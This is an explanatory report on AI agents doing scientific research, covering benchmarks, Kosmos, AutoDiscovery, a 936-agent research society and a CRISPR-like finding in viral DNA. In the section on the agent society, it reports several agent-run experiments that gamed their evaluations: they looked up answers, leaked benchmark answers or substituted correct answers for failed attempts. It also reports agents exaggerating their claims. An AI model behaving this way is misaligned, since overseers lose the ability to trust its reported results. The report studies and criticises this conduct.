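Another option is to use real data and hide a known fact about it. BixBench, which Bragg and colleagues list as a test of data science in biology, uses questions about analyses that experts had already completed, so its answers can still depend on those experts' choices. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench avoids this by removing information about how a biological dataset was made and testing whether the agent can recover it. In one task, the agent gets sequencing data from 12 samples and has to work out which two genes the experimenters had suppressed, and its answer is checked against the record of the experiment.

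Up to five experts attempted each problem. Problems that none of them solved stayed in the benchmark, labelled "human-difficult". They could stay because the answers don't depend on what the experts could find.

On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) leaderboard for November 5, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks first with 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6% and GPT-6 Astra with 79.3%. The figures imply about 270 attempts per model, so only about five correct answers separate first place from third. When models failed, they mostly gave a confident wrong answer instead of expressing uncertainty. These scores are far higher than those on DiscoveryBench, but the models are newer and each question has a single answer that a judge can check easily, so the difference doesn't show that agents are better at biology than at social science.

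That single answer also makes BioMysteryBench less realistic. Someone has already chosen the question and knows that the data can probably answer it. An agent exploring hospital records has to choose its own question without knowing whether the data can answer it. Identifying which gene an experimenter suppressed is also different from discovering what that gene does.

Even fixed questions can leave room for interpretation. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, agents answer quantitative business questions from spreadsheets and documents. The best model answers 71.3% correctly on a single attempt, and the best score falls to 62.5% when all five attempts must be right. In an earlier round, Artificial Analysis found that 57% of the failures it classified involved committing early to a wrong interpretation. If a question has more than one reasonable reading, some of those agents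 may have given a good answer to a reading that the answer key didn't cover.

A new experiment could settle a question without an answer key. The clinic could offer shorter waits to a random half of its patients and record how many came. If an agent predicted the result beforehand, it couldn't have remembered the answer, and its score wouldn't depend on a key writer's choices. But the experiment would take months and test only a few of the agent's hypotheses, and the clinic would first have to decide which ones were worth testing.

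## What happened when agents were used on real research data

A benchmark can test whether an agent finds a known fact hidden in a dataset, but scientists usually want to learn something nobody knows yet. Between November 2025 and November 2026, several groups published results from agents that explored real research data or ran their own experiments. People then had to work out which results were true, new and important.

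### Long runs on scientists' own data

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe Kosmos, a system that the company Edison Scientific built for runs of up to 12 hours. A scientist supplies a broad objective and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks, and in each task an agent either analyses the data with code or searches the literature. Kosmos summarises every result in a shared record, which its developers call a world model, and uses the record to choose the next tasks. In an average run, the agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a piece of code or a published paper.

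Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries, each from a different run.

| Data | Main finding | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals in the brains of cooled mice | Cooling mainly affects the recycling of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Compared it with the scientists' own analysis |
| Conditions during the manufacture of solar cells | Humidity during heating largely determines efficiency | Compared it with the scientists' own analysis |
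| Maps of neurons from five species | Numbers of connections follow a log-normal distribution | Compared it with an existing preprint |
| Genetic data on scarring of the heart | The protein SOD2 may reduce scarring | Analysed the same data separately |
| Genetic data on type 2 diabetes | A protective DNA variant may act through the gene SSR1 | Looked for support in other public data |
| Proteins in neurons from ten people with Alzheimer's disease | Proteins of the material around cells decline faster after the protein tau builds up | Repeated the analysis and examined a second dataset |
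| Gene activity in ageing mouse brains | Vulnerable neurons may expose a signal that leads immune cells to remove them | Repeated the analysis and examined other mouse and human data |

In the first three cases, experts had already reached an answer, so the runs tested whether Kosmos could reach it too. For the 15 chemicals that changed most in the mouse brains, Kosmos's estimates almost exactly matched the scientists' own (R² = 0.998). In the heart data, Kosmos and human analysts each identified 32 proteins, and 31 were the same. A scientist had told Kosmos which statistical packages to use for the heart data, so that run mainly shows that it could carry out a specified analysis.

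Some of this agreement could come from the models having seen the results in training. The mouse results were unpublished at the time, but the preprint about neurons was already online. Mitchener and colleagues repeated the neuron run with models trained before the preprint appeared, and Kosmos again found the preprint's main results. Kosmos also found that current in the solar cells falls as the amount of solvent vapour rises, which was a new result. The scientists later found the same relationship in a subset of their devices.

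### Accuracy by type of statement

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Expert scientists tried to reproduce each statement or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
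|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The gap still fits what happened in the seven discoveries. In the mouse brains, Kosmos correctly measured the changes in nucleotides, but then claimed to have ruled out that cells were making more of them from scratch. The data showed only how much of each chemical was present, and ruling out new production would require measurements over time.

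In the heart data, Kosmos proposed that a DNA variant affects SOD2 by disrupting the site where a small regulatory RNA binds. Databases of predicted binding sites show no such site there. In the diabetes data, it proposed that the protective variant works through a protein called ATF3. The evidence included a p-value of 0.042, which Kosmos found after checking several databases for any of 12 proteins. A value this close to 0.05 would be weak evidence unless it had been corrected for all of those comparisons. The outside data that the researchers consulted supported a role for the gene SSR1 but not specifically for ATF3.

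Researchers would still have a lot to check in Kosmos's output. A typical account of a discovery contains 25 claims, and about five would be wrong at the overall accuracy rate. The rate for data analysis was 85.5%, so if a conclusion depended on five independent analyses, all five would be right only 46% of the time. The evaluators judged whether each analysis was correct, not whether it was worth doing. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable and to invent measures that are hard to interpret.

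Seven research groups that worked with Edison estimated that reaching the findings of a 20-cycle Kosmos run would have taken them 6.1 months on average. A separate calculation, which allowed 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis, gave 4.1 months. Both are estimates of how much work Kosmos did, some of which may have been unnecessary, before subtracting the time experts need to find the wrong claims.

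### How independent the checks were

The last two discoveries in the list are the most ambitious, and their checks relied partly on the same kind of agent that had produced them. For the Alzheimer's data, the team gave Edison's data analysis agent the original dataset and the claim, including the exact point at which the decline speeds up. All five runs supported the claim. This shows that another agent could repeat the calculation, but the runs used the same data and may have repeated the original agent's mistakes. An agent may also be more likely to confirm a claim stated in its prompt.

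The second dataset was stronger evidence because it came from an earlier study of different neurons. The neurons with tau tangles had lower activity in the same set of genes. This supports the claim that the proteins decline, but a comparison of groups can't confirm when the decline speeds up.

In the ageing mice, Kosmos had found that the vulnerable neurons reduce the activity of genes for flippases, proteins that keep a certain fat molecule on the inside of the cell membrane. When that molecule reaches the outside, immune cells may treat it as an "eat-me" signal. The agents found the same reduction in gene activity in data from another research group, though the changes were smaller, and four of five runs also found it in human data. But all three datasets measure only gene activity, so they don't show that the molecule reached the surface or that immune cells removed the neurons. The proposed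 mechanism still needs a laboratory test.

### Leads that students examined

Experts who help develop a system may be more patient with it than other users. In spring 2026, students in a University of Washington class gave AutoDiscovery an outside trial. The system searches for results that surprise a language model. In the developers' earlier survey, 67% of the results that surprised the model also surprised raters, who typically spent about a minute on each. The students had several weeks and could compare the results with published research.

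Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* (September 2026) describes four of the class's ten projects. In data on lithium-ion batteries, AutoDiscovery found a correlation suggesting that routine tests of a battery's health make it age faster. The students recognised that a correlation couldn't establish this and that a controlled experiment was needed.

Another group used six million simulations of polymers, which are long chain molecules. Chemists have two standard ways to estimate an atom's charge, and an old rule predicts which atoms they disagree about most. AutoDiscovery found an apparent exception to the rule. The students traced the rule to its original paper and found no published explanation for the exception, so it was worth investigating but still unexplained.

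A third group wanted to switch proteins on with light by inserting a light-sensitive segment into them. AutoDiscovery found that successful insertions attached the segment at a few strong points instead of many weak ones. The pattern held for every design the group tested in the laboratory, and it matched an established principle of protein binding. This was the best-supported of the four leads, but also the least surprising to a specialist. If AutoDiscovery used the same laboratory results to find the pattern, those results are not an independent test of it.

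The fourth project mostly failed. In data from 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor configurations, about half of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses were illogical and none were worth pursuing. It did much better with measurements from real reactor experiments, where it found about 15 leads that might be worth following. The students blamed the simulated data, reasoning that AutoDiscovery judges surprise by what happens in the real world. That can't be the whole explanation, because the polymer data were simulated too. The language model may have had too little information about those reactor configurations to make sensible predictions.

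The students concluded that AutoDiscovery was most useful for suggesting ideas they might not have tested, and that checking its evidence took considerable expertise. Ai2 doesn't report how many leads from all ten projects held up when checked, so we can't calculate a success rate.

### Reviewers with and without the code

Agents can also check each other's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a twelve-week experiment in which agents run by 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed 936 studies. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, led the experiment. People chose the research topics and paid for the computing, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most studies were experiments on open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the agents could generate new data and rerun each other's tests.

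In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents announced corrections to their own claims before publishing them, with 32 corrections in total. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. The organisers had given negative results the same credit as positive ones, which removed one reason to search for a favourable analysis. When agents recalculated headline findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

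A reproducible number can still come from a faulty experiment. In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal whose reviewers at first read only the text of each submission. When the money for the reviewers temporarily ran out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to work out, another gave a model the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

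After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer significant. Recalculating the 91.7% from the output file would not have revealed the leak.

Reviewers who saw only the text had trouble telling faulty drafts from corrected ones. They identified the flaw in 11 of the 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the reviewers treated that disclosure as a fault.

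An editor also tested 276 of the reviewers' criticisms by turning them into programs and running them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (49%) overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). Text-only reviewers can therefore suggest useful checks, but an author who accepted all their major criticisms without testing them would abandon many sound conclusions.

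The agents were worst at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented it as proof that there was no effect, although a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The agent journal found exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by limits on their access to a model and described the result as a "collapse" in the model's ability to improve itself. Most agents ran on a few families of models, so a reviewing agent could easily share the author's misunderstanding.

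### How new the agents' ideas were

The organisers compared 202 of the agents' papers with 202 human preprints from the same months, using two Gemini models as judges. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for matching their claims to their evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance.

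These scores call for some caution because the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. The Gemini judges also read only text, and Maier reports that in a separate test, all 21 text-only judging set-ups failed a basic check that used papers with scrambled words.

A second comparison covered what the papers contributed to continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The organisers compared the agents' 125 main studies on this subject with 166 human papers that leading conferences had accepted.

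| Contribution | Agents' studies | Accepted human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one | 11% | 76% |

The agents usually built a small test, found a problem and stopped there. People who studied the same questions went on to develop a method or benchmark that others could use.

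Part of this gap comes from the choice of papers. Conferences select papers partly for being new and for improving on earlier methods, but the agents' studies weren't selected this way. The difference in novelty was much smaller in the comparison with ordinary preprints, which is fairer in this respect, but the judges were less trustworthy. The evidence suggests that the agents had fewer new ideas than human researchers, but it doesn't establish how many fewer.

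### The pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a finding from a much larger search. Its scientists asked Claude Mythos 5 agents to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports from Anthropic's preprint that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 separate sessions. One agent carried out each task and another reviewed it. They scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with the enzymes, and sent 19 reports to people.

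The announced finding came from a lead outside the main search. While reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The system it found has an enzyme, a neighbouring gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes, but the genes that normally accompany CRISPR are missing.

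Laboratory tests by Anthropic's scientists then showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. This is good evidence that the repeats do something, but the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs, and they don't know what the system is for.

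Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude found the system "autonomously", with only high-level direction from scientists. This describes the search itself reasonably well, since nobody told the agent to look for repeats beside that enzyme. But people chose the enzyme family and the database, reviewed the agents' reports, and did the laboratory work.

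Some biologists objected to calling the result a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post in which one of them argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The enzyme was already known, and the agents had found only the pattern around it.

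By this standard, the agents found a promising lead. Their work may still have been valuable, because someone has to notice a system before anyone can study it, and few people could read that much DNA in a day. The disagreement is partly about the word "discovery", which biologists use for findings of very different importance.

A dispute over who found the pattern first is more damaging to the claim of novelty. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found it and had been sharing its research with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. He wondered whether Anthropic's model had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies this, and people outside the company can't search the training data to check.

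If Mestre's team did find the pattern first, it is probably real, but Claude wasn't the first to see it. The agent's literature search could not have found the earlier work if it was unpublished. A search that finds nothing shows only that a result doesn't appear in the sources the agent could read. The same limit applies to the students' polymer result and to any other finding judged to be new on the basis of a literature search.

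### Testing hypotheses with new experiments

An agent with a fixed dataset often ends up with several explanations that fit the data equally well, as the clinic agent did for long waits. A laboratory experiment can resolve some of these cases by changing one thing and measuring what happens. Zitnik notes that a computer can check many mathematical ideas almost for free, whereas tests in biology are slow, expensive and only partly informative.

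Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden reduced the human work involved by connecting language models to an automated laboratory. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes their system, which studies brewer's yeast. Language models and an automated reasoning program propose hypotheses and experiments based on the yeast's genome, its chemistry and earlier research. The laboratory includes Eve, a robot originally designed to search for drugs. After each experiment, the system evaluates the results and uses them to refine its hypotheses.

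Suppose a system that can run lab experiments proposes that a certain nutrient protects yeast from a toxin. It could grow yeast with the toxin alone, the nutrient alone, both, and neither. It would take the measurements after settling on the hypothesis, so they could not have suggested the hypothesis. It would also control which yeast got the nutrient, so a difference in growth would be much better evidence of a cause than a correlation in old data.

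New experiments don't remove every source of error. The robot could add the wrong amount of a substance, or the system could misinterpret a correct result, as the agents that studied language models often did. A good experiment also has to rule out other explanations. For example, the nutrient might help the yeast grow by binding to the toxin in the liquid, without changing anything inside the cells.

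Wik says the system validated new biological discoveries, but doesn't name them or say how many hypotheses failed. The university's announcement is therefore evidence that agents can complete the loop from hypothesis to experiment, but not of how often they succeed. Ross King, who led the research, expects such systems to take over routine cycles of testing, while people set priorities and interpret the results.

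### What people chose to publish

These projects are hard to compare because people selected the results in different ways.

| Project | Known output or starting point | What people presented |
|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Three or four reports from each run, plus some preliminary runs | One discovery from each of seven runs |
| AutoDiscovery class | 25 proposals, from which staff chose ten projects | Four projects |
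| Anthropic's DNA search | 3,564 scored protein families and 19 reports | One finding |
| Society of agents | 936 studies | The full archive |
| Chalmers laboratory | No count in the university's announcement | An account of the system as a whole |

The seven Kosmos runs presumably produced 21 to 28 reports, so the published discoveries are probably the best of a larger set. Preliminary runs on three of the datasets gave different results when people prepared the data differently. Mitchener and colleagues also warn that separate runs may not find the same things, and that the wording of the objective affects what Kosmos investigates. Seven good discoveries would be much less impressive from 200 runs than from ten, because experts would have had to read many poor reports to find them.

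People also shaped one of the published reports directly. For the Alzheimer's discovery, Kosmos wrote one set of reports after 8 cycles and another after 35. The team preferred the story in the earlier set, so they wrote new titles and summaries based on it. Kosmos then produced a final report from these and the results of all 35 cycles. Kosmos still did the analyses, but the final report doesn't show what it would have emphasised without help.

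Selection can also happen before a run starts. The staff of the AutoDiscovery class chose projects partly for their potential to produce meaningful findings, and sometimes helped narrow the data, so the results may be better than a user would get with an arbitrary dataset. Scientists normally choose promising data and publish their most interesting results, but this means readers can't tell from the published successes how often an agent's findings are true.

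Reporting every run solves part of the problem. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reported all five final runs of a system that chooses its own question and writes a paper. Each run produced a paper whose results a program could recompute. AI reviewers, who read only the papers, judged them to be at or near the standard of a workshop, which is less selective than a main conference. However, Fujimura had also used 13 earlier runs to develop the system, and found that changing one or two sentences about the research area coincided with large changes in the questions it chose. The five final runs therefore show how the system performed after a person had found wording that worked.

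*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) accompanies a collection of research that agents produced without scientific input from people. The paper links to all the drafts, but its authors vouch only for the claims they reviewed and the checks they describe, so anyone who wants to use the rest has to check it first.
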